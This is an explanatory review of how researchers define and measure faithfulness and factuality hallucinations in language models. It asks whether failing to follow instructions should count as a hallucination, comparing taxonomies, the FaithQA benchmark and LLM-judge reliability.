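# Faithfulness hallucination in language models, and whether failures to follow instructions should count

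## What faithfulness and factuality mean, and how the two came to be separated

A language model produces text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Most models people use today are instruction-tuned, which means that developers first train them on a very large body of text and then on requests paired with good responses, so that they carry out a user's request rather than merely continue the user's text. Their output is nearly always fluent, but some of it is wrong. Researchers call many of these errors hallucinations and commonly sort them into two families. A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world or can't be checked against them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user asked for or supplied, or contradicts itself.

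It is unclear where faithfulness hallucination ends. A summary that misreports its document clearly counts. A reply that is in the wrong language, wanders off topic or declines the task is harder to classify, because it may contain nothing false. Should failing to do what the user asked count as a hallucination on its own? And how much do published hallucination rates, and the model rankings based on them, depend on the answer?

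### From translation to summaries

The word "hallucination" first had a favourable sense in AI. According to *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024), computer vision researchers around 2000 used it for carefully inventing extra pixels to make a low-resolution image more useful. Vision researchers later used it for errors, such as a caption that mentions an object missing from the picture, which is close to its meaning in research on text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defends this use of the word by analogy with psychology. A person who hallucinates perceives something that feels real although nothing external causes it, and a hallucinated sentence likewise reads as if it were based on something.

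The negative sense of "hallucination" took hold in machine translation. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018, usually cited under the name of another of its authors, Katherine Lee), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues found that neural translation systems sometimes produced output "completely untethered from the source material". They called these outputs hallucinations and could find them with a simple search. This report calls such output detached translation. According to the history of the term in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the original definition centred on changes to an input sentence that made the translation lose its connection with it. The source sentence was the only standard. Truth could hardly have been one, because a good translation of a false sentence is itself false.

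Summarization was a harder case because a summary makes claims about the world as well as about a document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the input document. Paraphrases of the document and statements that follow from it did not count as hallucinations. They divided hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination uses terms from the document but misrepresents them, while an extrinsic hallucination adds something the document does not contain.

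The paper's main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary began with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan's name and the office both appear in the article, but nothing in it describes him as a former mayor, so the error is intrinsic. Another system dated the election to 2016. The date is correct, but it is an extrinsic hallucination because the article gives no year. The BBC journalist who wrote the published summary had also added the year.

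To measure how often this happens, Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from neural systems and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary, and a summary counted as hallucinated if all three agreed on at least one word. By this measure, the systems hallucinated in 73.1 to 79.3 percent of their summaries, and the journalists in 76.9 percent of theirs. The journalists had written theirs as opening lines for readers, and such lines draw on background knowledge that the rest of the article does not repeat, so their additions were presumably true. The researchers also assumed this and did not check it, but the figure still suggests that a measure of faithfulness can count true statements as hallucinations.

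For each hallucinated summary from a system, annotators looked for supporting evidence in the article, on Wikipedia or through Google. The best of the four systems, which started from a model already trained on a large amount of general text, produced faithful summaries 26.9 percent of the time. Another 7.8 percent of its summaries were unfaithful but factual, so about one in nine of its hallucinated summaries was true. Across the study, more than 90 percent of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. For the systems of 2020, then, the distinction between faithfulness and truth mattered more in principle than in practice, because summaries that departed from the document were usually false. We can infer little from that proportion about current models, whose training covers far more facts. Even in this study, 6.6 percent of the pretrained system's extrinsic hallucinations were factual, compared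 with 2.2 percent for a system without such training.

Maynez and colleagues did not consider every hallucination a fault, although the word is now mostly used as a criticism. They held that an addition is acceptable if it improves the summary and is true to the document and its background, but they acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this.

Ji and colleagues extended this vocabulary from summarization to text generation in general. Their survey defined hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and this became the standard definition. They kept the two types of hallucination but defined them slightly more sharply. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, the source text dates the US regulator's approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, and the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination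 is neither supported nor contradicted by the source. In their example, the summary includes the claim that China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, while the source text mentions trials but not China.

Ji and colleagues also defined faithfulness as consistency with the source, which makes it the opposite of hallucination, and factuality as agreement with facts about the world. Other researchers had treated the source itself as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms synonyms. Ji and colleagues followed Maynez and colleagues in keeping them separate.

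The distinction between faithfulness and factuality depends on what counts as the "source", a term that was already hard to apply to some tasks. In summarization the source is a document, and in data-to-text generation it is a table. In conversation it may be the earlier turns, some outside text, or both. For question answering, Ji and colleagues found no standard definition and noted that researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source. But if world knowledge is the source, being faithful to it is the same as being factually correct.

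### A taxonomy for models that often have no source

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the word "hallucination" spread well beyond the people who had been using it. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for papers published between 2013 and October 2023 and gathered 333 definitions of AI hallucination. Hardly any of the definitions from outside computer science predated ChatGPT. The definitions were inconsistent, and some contradicted each other.

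Lei Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed a new classification in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, later published in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*. They thought the division into intrinsic and extrinsic was too closely tied to particular tasks to suit a general-purpose model. The question "Who invented the telephone?", for example, comes with no document to support or contradict an answer, so the right answer and a wrong one would both be extrinsic. Huang and colleagues also considered that users expect these models to follow their directions, and that most of the errors that come to light concern facts. They therefore divided hallucinations into two types, factuality and faithfulness, according to what the output conflicts with.

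Factuality hallucinations come in two kinds. In a factual contradiction, the output conflicts with established information about the world, as when a model says that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, which is usually credited to Alexander Graham Bell. In a factual fabrication, the model invents the thing it describes, so there is no established information to check the output against. For example, a model might list the extinction of the "Parisian tiger" among the effects of building the Eiffel Tower.

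On the faithfulness side there are three subtypes:

- Instruction inconsistency: the output does not do what the user asked. A user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?", and the model replies, in English, that the capital of France is Paris.
- Context inconsistency: the output conflicts with text that the user supplied. The user's passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's version places it in mountain ranges.
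- Logical inconsistency: the output conflicts with itself. Working through the equation 2x + 3 = 11, the model correctly reaches 2x = 8, correctly proposes to divide both sides by 2, and then gives a value for x other than 4.

Huang and colleagues limited the first of these to unintended departures from harmless requests. They excluded cases where a model departs from an instruction to respect safety guidelines.

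Context inconsistency is close to what was earlier called intrinsic hallucination. Instruction inconsistency is a larger change, because an output can contradict the statements in a document, but a request contains no statement about the world to contradict. The reply "The capital of France is Paris" fails to provide the requested translation without contradicting the request. With this subtype, faithfulness came to cover following a request as well as agreeing with a text, and some later researchers have stretched it to cover any departure from what the user asked.

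Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, divide hallucinations into three kinds: conflict with the user's input, conflict with what the model has already written, and conflict with facts. They divide the input into the task instruction, which is the request itself, and the task input, which is the material to work on, such as a document to summarize. If a summary of a passage about a friend called Hill renames him Lucas, it contradicts the task input, which Zhang and colleagues regard as the conventional kind of hallucination. They think a response that contradicts the task instruction typically reflects a misunderstanding of what the user wanted, but they still count both as conflicts with the user's input. The two surveys also use the word "context" differently. Huang and colleagues use it for the text that the user supplied. Zhang and colleagues call a hallucination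 "context-conflicting" when it clashes with the model's own earlier output, which Huang and colleagues would mostly call a logical inconsistency.

The older division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations is still used alongside the division into faithfulness and factuality. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) presents both as basic and notes that they overlap, with intrinsic close to faithfulness and extrinsic close to factuality. The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed. Cossio applies it to text that is inconsistent with the model's training data, as well as to text that the input can neither support nor refute. Cossio's example of an extrinsic hallucination is the Parisian tiger, which counts as a factual fabrication under another scheme.

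### Faithful but false, true but unfaithful

Faithfulness and factuality are different standards, so an output can meet either one without meeting the other. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the user's text and request | A summary repeats an article's correct date for the approval of the Ebola vaccine. | A user supplies a passage in which Edison invents the telephone, and the summary repeats the claim. |
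| Unfaithful to the user's text or request | A summary adds the correct year of an election that the article leaves undated. A model answers the question about the capital of France when the user wanted it in Spanish. | A summary moves the approval of the Ebola vaccine from 2019 to 2021. |

Nobody disagrees about the lower right-hand case. The case above it is less clear-cut, but most people would say that the summarizer did its job and that the passage was at fault. A user who wanted the facts checked would disagree, but would have to ask for that.

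The lower-left box is a problem because it combines two different kinds of case. When the model gave the correct election year, it did the task and added something extra, but when it answered "Paris", it did a different task. Liu and colleagues describe a third case that belongs in this box. A model receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Liu and colleagues expect a researcher who works on summarization to call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, and one who works on open-ended question answering to disagree because it is true. Neither researcher is mistaken, since they are applying different standards and "hallucination" can refer to either.

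Some unfaithful outputs are neither true nor false about the world. If the model returns the English question untranslated, or declines to translate it, the user hasn't got a translation, so the output is unfaithful in Huang and colleagues' sense. But neither the repeated question nor a bare refusal makes any claim about France.

### How researchers count hallucinations

A hallucination rate is the share of outputs labelled as hallucinations, so it depends on both what gets the label and which outputs are included in the total. If a model is asked 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines the other 30, its wrong answers make up 10 percent of all outputs, about 14 percent of attempted answers, and 25 percent of the cases where it didn't answer correctly. Any of these figures could be reported as the model's hallucination rate.

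Published measures differ in this way. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarize, computes its rate only on the articles that a model summarizes. It also reports an answer rate, since a model could otherwise improve its score by refusing difficult articles. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the last of the three totals. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, the rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and unattempted questions. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it did not know, so a model can do well without knowing much. On that test, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent.

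The simplest way to label outputs is exact-match scoring, in which a program marks an output correct only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually after standardizing capitals and punctuation. This works for short answers and little else. If the reference is "Paris", then "It's Paris", "Lyon", "París" and "I don't know" all score zero. Exact match can show that an output differs from the reference, but not whether the model invented something, used the wrong language or declined to answer. Anyone who counts every mismatch as a hallucination is therefore using a very broad definition, perhaps without meaning to.

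Researchers used to rely on human graders for longer outputs. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) still treats human experts as the gold standard but calls them prohibitively slow and expensive. The usual substitute is an LLM judge, a strong language model that receives written grading instructions and another model's output, then returns a verdict.

It is still unclear how far to trust these verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models on three benchmarks, using 541,000 judgments. Compared with a measure that corrects for chance, raw agreement overstated the judges' ability to tell outputs apart by 33 to 41 percentage points. The correction matters because if 90 percent of a set of summaries are sound, a judge that approves every summary will agree with the correct labels 90 percent of the time without detecting any of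 the unsound ones. The judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks, with models moving by as many as 14 places.

Even a perfectly reliable judge would apply only the definition it is given. It would flag the answer about Paris if told to flag any response that fails to do what the user asked, but not if told to flag false claims.

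## The view that any departure from the instruction is a hallucination

A judge applies the broad definition if it is told to flag every response that fails to do what the user asked. Researchers who hold this view reason that people ask a general-purpose model for stories, translations, lists and reasoning from false premises. No single test of truth fits all of these tasks, but they are all requests from a user.

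### The argument from fiction

Du, Wang and colleagues (2023) made this argument early, in *Quantifying and Attributing the Hallucination of Large Language Models via Association Analysis*. Previous definitions had described hallucinated text as unfaithful, untruthful, illogical or contradictory, but Du and colleagues pointed out that a user may want such text. Someone who asks for a novel wants invented people and events. If a user asks what would follow if insulators conducted electricity, an answer based on the real properties of insulators doesn't address the question. Du and colleagues therefore based their definition on the model's purpose. They wrote, "The ultimate goal of the LLM is to follow human instructions", and defined hallucinations as "generations of the model that violate the human instructions".

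They also give the definition as a formula. Let C be the context, such as the earlier conversation, I the instruction, and T the task, such as summarization. Let Y be the ideal output and Y′ the output that the model actually produced. The model hallucinates when

P(Y′ | C, I, T) ≠ P(Y | C, I, T)

or in words, when the probability of the actual output, given the context, instruction and task, differs from the probability of the ideal one. Taken literally, this is an odd test. Two good stories can have different probabilities, and a bad answer can happen to be exactly as probable as a good one. The formula makes more sense as a comparison between the range of outputs a model tends to give and the range it ought to give, but then it describes the model and can't label a single reply. The verbal definition does the real work.

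The argument from fiction shows only that a false output isn't necessarily a hallucination, since the user may have asked for something false. The broad definition also requires that a true output count as a hallucination if the user asked for something else. Du and colleagues reach that conclusion by adding their premise about the model's goal. A critic could accept the premise and still ask why missing the goal should be called a hallucination rather than simply a failure.

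One experiment by Du and colleagues gives the view better support. They wrote 150 problems whose statements all contradicted common knowledge, such as "Insulator can conduct electricity", and asked five OpenAI models whether the statements supported or contradicted one another. GPT-3 and GPT-4, the oldest and newest of the five, both had relatively high hallucination rates. Du and colleagues think that GPT-3 failed because OpenAI had not trained it to follow instructions, and that GPT-4 failed because its strong grasp of ordinary facts interfered with following the instruction to suppose otherwise. If so, a model can fail a task by relying on true facts that it was told to set aside.

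The evidence for that explanation is indirect. Du and colleagues could not access the relevant probabilities in OpenAI's models, so they used a different model, RoBERTa-Large, to estimate how much less likely each statement became when they made it false. Larger drops were generally associated with more failures, but for GPT-4, whose behavior most needed explaining, the association was not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

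### One unmet requirement is enough

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, gave the same idea a stricter formal definition. They define F(q) as the set of all acceptable responses to a query q. The set may contain only one response if q is a closed question, or many if it is an open-ended request. Any response outside F(q) is a hallucination, even if it shares some content with a response in the set.

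Li and colleagues define a response as a faithfulness hallucination if it fails to satisfy at least one member of I(q), the set of instructions and constraints that the user states or implies in the query q. This definition does not depend on whether the response is true, and they say explicitly that its content may be factually correct.

Their example is a request for two pieces of information: when Joe Biden took office as president, and whom he defeated. They consider two replies:

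- "Biden secured the Democratic presidential nomination in 2019." This meets neither requirement. (It is also false, since he secured the nomination in 2020.)
- "Biden assumed the office of U.S. President on January 20, 2021." This is true and meets the first requirement, but it leaves out Donald Trump.

Li and colleagues count both replies as faithfulness hallucinations, the second to a lesser degree. The formula doesn't distinguish degrees, because one unmet requirement is enough to make a reply a hallucination. To measure how badly a reply fails, we would have to add something, such as the share of requirements it misses, which is two out of two for the first reply and one out of two for the second.

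Li and colleagues also offer a more detailed version, which splits the query and the response into their smallest units of meaning. A response counts as a hallucination if the query contains a requirement that no single unit of the response satisfies. This works for the Biden question, where one statement could supply the date and another the opponent, but it works badly for requirements that apply to a whole response, such as that a poem have four stanzas. The simpler version avoids this problem because it checks the whole response against each requirement.

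Deciding what belongs in the two sets is a harder problem. Li and colleagues admit that their definition compares strings of text, so a correct answer in unexpected words would count as a hallucination if nobody had listed it in F(q). Exact-match scoring has the same weakness. Implied requirements are even less settled. A person who asks a question in English presumably wants the answer in English, and perhaps also wants it to be short, polite and free of digressions. A grader who reads more of these requirements into the query will fail more responses.

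### Translation as an instruction to follow

In machine translation, the case for the broad definition starts from a change in the technology. Older systems were trained only on pairs of translated sentences, so they could do nothing but translate. They could drift from the source, but they had no instruction to disobey. A general-purpose language model translates because a user asks it to, and it may do something else instead. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, conclude that definitions based only on the source text are no longer sufficient. They propose to count as a hallucination "any output that deviates from the explicit and implicit constraints" of the instruction and the source.

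They divide the results into two classes. Instruction Detachment covers output that ignores the translation request, and Source Detachment covers output that attempts the translation but adds or repeats material that the source doesn't support. Their examples show how different these can be:

| Class | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Detachment | Untranslated content | A user wants a casual English message in Chinese, and the model rewrites it in tidier English. |
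| Instruction Detachment | Incorrect target language | A user wants a heading about small arms in Japanese, and the model translates it into Chinese. |
| Source Detachment | Extraneous addition | The source mentions getting a television box, and the translation adds that the speaker bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. |
| Source Detachment | Repetition | After translating a sentence about a hotel, the model repeats one Chinese character over and over. |

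Only the Tmall example contains an invented fact. The heading was translated accurately, but into Chinese instead of Japanese. For a user who reads Chinese, critics seem right that this is nothing like a hallucination. But people often request translations into languages they can't read, and a user who knows neither language could mistake the Chinese text for Japanese and paste it into a Japanese document.

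The same group went further in *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the internal features that start a translation. They classified all translations unfaithful to the source as hallucinations, including output in an unexpected language, empty output and refusals to translate, among which they counted merely repeating the source. For this they cite the taxonomy of Huang and colleagues, whose category of instruction inconsistency does cover a model that answers a question instead of translating it. Empty output fits that category poorly, since there is no text to be inconsistent, but it does fit the broad definition, because the user asked for a translation and didn't get one.

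The category is still used outside translation. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, list "Input Confliction" as a type of faithfulness hallucination, meaning text that contradicts the user's instruction or query. *HalluClear* (2026) applies the idea to agents, models that carry out tasks by operating a computer screen. One of its subtypes covers agents that disregard or fail to carry out an instruction about a specific step, so a hallucination can be a click on the wrong button, without any written claim.

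### Intent hallucination

Hao, Yu and You (2025) give the most developed version of the broad view in *Beyond Facts*. They studied requests with several conditions, where a model often meets some and neglects the rest. They call the result intent hallucination and trace it to omission, where the response ignores part of the request, and misinterpretation, where it responds to something the request didn't contain. An example of misinterpretation is when a user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, and the model writes a summary anyway.

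They define intent hallucination formally by first breaking a query q into a set of intent constraints, C(q), each a short statement of one thing the response must do. Ideally, the model's output depends on exactly that set. In practice, they suggest, the model may behave as if it had received a different set, Ĉ(q), with a constraint missing or replaced. An intent hallucination is the gap between the response to Ĉ(q) and the response that C(q) requires.

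#### Scoring a response

Hao and colleagues measure the gap with what they call the Constraint Score. A language model, GPT-4o in their experiments, extracts the constraints and sorts them into three groups. Mandatory constraints concern the location, time, subject and action, and have a weight of 3. Important ones concern qualifiers and quantities, and have a weight of 2. Everything else is optional, with a weight of 1. The judge then decides, yes or no, whether the response satisfies each constraint. If W<sub>t</sub> is the total weight of all the constraints and W<sub>s</sub> the weight of those satisfied, then

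Constraint Score = 10 × W<sub>s</sub> / W<sub>t</sub>

One question from Hao and colleagues asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century, excluding anyone born in England or Portugal. Suppose the judge finds three mandatory constraints (European explorers, a voyage around the world, a date before the 18th century), one important constraint (three names) and one optional constraint (the excluded birthplaces, since Hao and colleagues list exclusions as an example of optional constraints). With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the total is 3 × 3 + 2 + 1 = 12. GPT-4o's list included Ferdinand Magellan, who was born in Portugal. If the response meets every other constraint, it earns 11 of the 12 points and scores 9.2 out of 10.

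Hao and colleagues treat scores of 9 and above as strong adherence, so their own leading example of an intent hallucination could pass as a good answer. The score depends heavily on the judge. If the judge treats the birthplaces as a qualifier, with a weight of 2, the result is 11 out of 13, or 8.5. Magellan died in the Philippines before his expedition got home, so strictly he didn't circumnavigate the globe. A judge who counted that against the answer under the first weighting would give 8 out of 12, or 6.7, which falls in the range for major intent hallucinations.

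In a check on 1,000 responses, the Constraint Score was much closer to human grades than a language model's simple rating from 1 to 10. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences from the human grades, was 0.50, against 4.72 for the simple rating. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because the human graders also divided the request into constraints and calculated a Constraint Score. The check shows that GPT-4o can apply the method much as people do, but not whether people who had never seen the method would grade the same way.

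#### The benchmark and its results

The FaithQA benchmark contains 20,068 problems. Of these, 5,000 test omission, with 3,000 factual questions that call for a list and 2,000 requests for stories or poems with several constraints. The other 15,068 test misinterpretation by leaving out something the task needs. In 3,210, the model has to judge how well a response answers a query in light of an article, but the query, the response or the article is missing. In the remaining 11,858, it has to relate or summarize three articles but receives only two.

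Hao and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To save money, they used random samples of 150 questions. The table gives the share of perfect responses, those with a Constraint Score of 10.

| Task | Lowest share | Highest share | GPT-4o's share | GPT-4o's average Constraint Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual list | 20% (Mistral 7B) | 57% (Llama 3 70B) | 49% | 8.62 |
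| Story | 8% (Mistral 7B) | 38% (GPT-4o) | 38% | 7.99 |
| Poem | 7% (Mistral 7B) | 60% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 40% | 8.29 |
| Judging a response, one input missing | 7% (Llama 3 70B) | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 9% | 5.73 |
| Relating three articles, one missing | 7% (Llama 3 70B) | 22% (Mistral 7B) | 12% | 6.83 |
| Summarizing three articles, one missing | 4% (Llama 3 70B) | 11% (Mistral 7B) | 6% | 7.60 |

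These models all date from 2024 and are now several generations old. None was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often current models fail, and they do not reflect everyday use because Hao and colleagues designed the problems to provoke failures. They do show what the broad definition counts as hallucination.

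Under this view, models hallucinate more often as requests get longer. GPT-4o wrote perfect stories 53 percent of the time when given up to four constraints and 22 percent of the time when given more, and the other models for which Hao and colleagues report this split showed similar drops. Hao and colleagues take this as evidence that models get worse as constraints accumulate, but some of the drop would occur even if models followed each constraint equally well. A model that meets each constraint 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, will meet every constraint in 66 percent of responses when there are four and 43 percent when there are eight. The pattern was less regular on the factual questions, where Llama 3 70B did better on the harder questions about culture and history than on the easier ones.

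The tasks with a missing input make the best case for Hao and colleagues' approach. Ideally, the model notices the gap and either asks for the missing text or declines the task. Most responses did neither. Some models made up the missing third article and analysed it alongside the two real ones. When the query was missing, GPT-4o sometimes assessed how well the response summarized the article instead of how well it answered the query. The invented articles are fabrications under any definition, but the idea of intent hallucination adds an explanation of how they arise: the model proceeds as if the user had supplied three articles, and then has to produce the contents of the third.

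These tasks also show that a grader can use the broad definition without penalizing every refusal. A model that declines to compare three articles hasn't followed the literal instruction, but Hao and colleagues count declining as correct because the user wanted an analysis of real articles and the model couldn't give one. They judge the response by what the user was trying to get, which is a more sensible standard than the wording of the request but harder for a grader to establish.

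In some cases, the model described the missing article as hypothetical before inventing its contents, so the user would know that the article wasn't real. Hao and colleagues still treat this as a failure to follow the instruction, and under the broad definition it is one, but it doesn't deceive anybody the way an undisclosed invention does.

#### Failing answers that were true

The broad definition makes a practical difference because many of the answers it counts as hallucinations are factually accurate, so a fact-checker would not catch them. Hao and colleagues checked the imperfect answers to the factual questions, using repeated judgments by GPT-4o and then Wikipedia. They report that the share of accurate answers varied by topic and difficulty, from 30 to 64 percent for GPT-4o, 14 to 67 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 84 to 98 percent for Llama 3 8B.

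These numbers contradict the conclusion Hao and colleagues draw, that fact-checking is less effective at catching the failures of larger models. Within each family of models, the larger model had the lower reported share of accurate answers among its failures, so fact-checking should catch more of them. Either the conclusion is wrong or the column actually gives the share of failing answers with a factual error. In the second case, only 2 to 16 percent of Llama 3 8B's failing answers were accurate, rather than 84 to 98 percent. GPT-4o's results are safer to use, because the share of its failing answers that were accurate is 30 to 64 percent on one reading and 36 to 70 percent on the other, and a fact-checker would have passed a substantial part of them either way.

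The Magellan answer is still a reason for some caution. GPT-4o correctly noted that Magellan was originally from Portugal, but by including him in a list of explorers not born there, it also implied that he belonged on the list. A checker who looks only at the individual sentences will call the answer accurate, while one who considers what a user would infer from the whole list may not.

### Whether the word still adds anything to "error"

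The main objection to this view is that it makes "hallucination" a synonym for "error". In Li and colleagues' formula, F(q) contains every acceptable response, and a hallucination is any response outside it. But any unacceptable response is a wrong response, so a hallucination rate under this definition is an error rate.

Du and colleagues' study suggests that this happens in practice. For their knowledge questions and counterfactual problems, two people checked each output, and it was labeled a hallucination if either found a factual error or a mistake in reasoning. They report that GPT-4 hallucinated on 19.5 percent of its explanations of rare Wikipedia terms, but they could have reported the same result by saying that it got 19.5 percent of them wrong.

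The broad definition's loss of information is a bigger problem than its redundancy. A poem with the wrong number of words in a line, a common failure in FaithQA, and a summary of a nonexistent article both count as imperfect, although only the summary could give someone false information. Liu and colleagues ask what it would mean to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". Under the broad definition, it could mean that a model has become better at counting words. They want to separate hallucination from errors, such as planning errors, that a model can make even when it represents the world correctly. *Machine Mirages* (2025) uses a still narrower definition, which reserves hallucination for the fabrication of nonexistent content and treats misaligned intent as a different kind of error.

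Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) offer evidence in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that the problem is widespread. They reviewed text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and concluded that most measure "one undifferentiated error rate". They mainly object to mixing confident errors with admissions of uncertainty, which isn't specific to the broad definition, but counting every failure as a hallucination makes the mixing worse.

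Another objection is that this view can contradict a paper's own description of hallucination. Huang and colleagues open their survey by describing hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content", but their taxonomy includes instruction inconsistency, which they illustrate with the true statement "The capital of France is Paris". Yang and colleagues have the same problem, since they introduce hallucination as the confident statement of incorrect facts and later include conflicts with the instruction. Li and colleagues avoid it because their informal definition covers responses that are "factually inaccurate or contextually disconnected", and the answer about Paris could count as contextually disconnected.

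This inconsistency is fairly easy to repair. Huang and colleagues note that large language models' hallucinations mostly concern facts, so we can read their opening line as describing the typical case. A defender can also drop the requirement that a hallucination be false, as Du and colleagues did. In their view, the older definitions missed outputs such as true replies to the wrong request.

The charge of emptiness is harder to answer. One of several replies is that supporters of the broad view don't count every departure as a hallucination. Huang and colleagues leave out deviations that serve safety guidelines. When Du and colleagues looked for the causes of instruction failures, they set aside tasks that were too complex for the model and instructions that were unclear. *HalluClear* has a separate category, not counted as hallucination, for agents that reach a valid result by a different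 route from the expected one. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations from other agent errors on the ground that hallucinations often arise within the agent's own processing. That distinction has some use for agents, which can also fail because a website is down or a tool returns bad data. It has little use for a chatbot that answers from a prompt alone, because nearly all of its mistakes arise inside the model. The other exclusions are reasonable, but they only remove things that most people wouldn't call errors or would blame on the user, so the broad definition of hallucination is still close to "error for which the model is responsible".

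Defenders can also argue that a researcher who reports subtypes such as omissions, misinterpretations and factual errors separately loses no information by putting them under one heading. Nobody minds that "illness" covers both measles and a broken heart valve. This is a fair defence of the taxonomies but a weaker defence of the word "hallucination", because "error" would serve equally well as the heading and wouldn't suggest to the public that a model had made something up.

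I think the best reply is Hao and colleagues' formal definition, which is narrower than the way they apply it. On that definition, an intent hallucination occurs when a model responds to a set of constraints that the user never gave, so the term means something more specific than a departure from the instruction. It also preserves the old comparison with perception, since the model behaves as though something were in the prompt that isn't there. An analysis of an article that nobody supplied fits this definition. The answer about Paris fits too, if the model took a request for a translation as a question about geography. But a poem with nine words in a line that should have eight need not fit. The model may have responded to the right constraint and been unable to satisfy it, in which case the constraints it responded to, Ĉ(q), are the same as those the user gave, C(q), and there was no intent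 hallucination. The Constraint Score can't distinguish a misread request from a failed attempt, because it records only that the response broke a constraint, and both can produce the same text.

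## The view that a hallucination must contain a false claim

Liu and colleagues define a hallucination as output that gets the world wrong. Under this definition, a model that misreads a request, or reads it correctly but falls short, has not hallucinated if every statement in its reply is true. Researchers disagree about which world an output should match (a document, a web page, or the facts at large), so anyone who uses the definition must specify one.

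### The definition

The definition has five parts:

- The reference world, W, is whatever settles the truth for the task. Formally, W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories, including instructions and earlier dialogue, and R is the set of rules for which states and histories can go together.
- The view, V(W, x), is the part of W that is relevant to the input x and that the model is supposed to have access to.
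- The conflict policy, P, determines which source wins when two disagree. A retrieved document might override what the model remembers from training, for example.
- The claims, C(y), are the smallest separately checkable statements that the output y expresses and that a user can observe.
- The truth function, T<sub>W,P</sub>(x, c), labels each claim c true, false or unknown.

An output y hallucinates, relative to W and P, if and only if

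T<sub>W,P</sub>(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

On this view, one false claim is enough for an answer to count as a hallucination, even if the answer is long and mostly accurate. An answer that ignores everything the user asked for doesn't count unless it also contains a false claim.

In the Sherlock Holmes case, the verdict depends on W. If W is the user's passage, which gives Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and P ranks the passage above outside knowledge, then the model's claim that Holmes has no real address is false and the reply hallucinates. If W is the actual world, the claim is true, and the answer the user presumably wanted, "221B Baker Street", is false. Readers can't tell from either verdict what the model did unless the researcher also states W.

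Liu and colleagues think this explains some puzzling results. A model can become more faithful in its summaries but less accurate about the world, because the two tests use different reference worlds. Letting a model look up documents changes its view V, which they expect to help a lot with factual questions but much less with tasks such as navigating a website, where the relevant truth is the current state of the page.

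The definition is narrower than it first appears because it excludes claims labeled "unknown". In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a retrieved document says that Freedonia is a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model names a capital anyway and adds that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues mark the capital as false but the population as unknown. If the model had invented only the population, it would not have hallucinated under their definition, although most people would say it had made something up. The definition also excludes many of the unsupported additions that earlier researchers called extrinsic hallucinations. A benchmark designer can include these cases by declaring the source complete and treating anything missing from it as false, but then a summarizer that adds the correct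 year of an election would again count as hallucinating.

### Wrong beliefs, wrong plans and ignored goals

Liu and colleagues give an example for agents in which the user tells the model to find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form's only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but the model says it will click the Submit button and issues a click on a button that doesn't exist. Here W is the structure of the page, and the policy P is that the page overrides the instruction. The policy matters because the instruction itself presupposes a Submit button. The click falsely implies that there is one, so the agent has hallucinated, even though it was trying to follow the instruction exactly.

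They distinguish three kinds of agent error:

| Error | The agent's beliefs | What goes wrong | An illustration on the payment form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrong about the environment | The agent acts on something untrue | It tries to click a Submit button that isn't there. |
| Planning error | Correct | The agent chooses the wrong action | It knows the card number is missing and clicks "Confirm Payment" anyway. |
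| Instruction-following failure | Correct | The agent ignores the goal | It knows the user wants to pay and goes off to read the returns policy. |

Only the first illustration comes from Liu and colleagues, but the other two fit their descriptions. Liu and colleagues want agent benchmarks to score these things separately, so that "hallucination" doesn't come to mean any failure by an agent.

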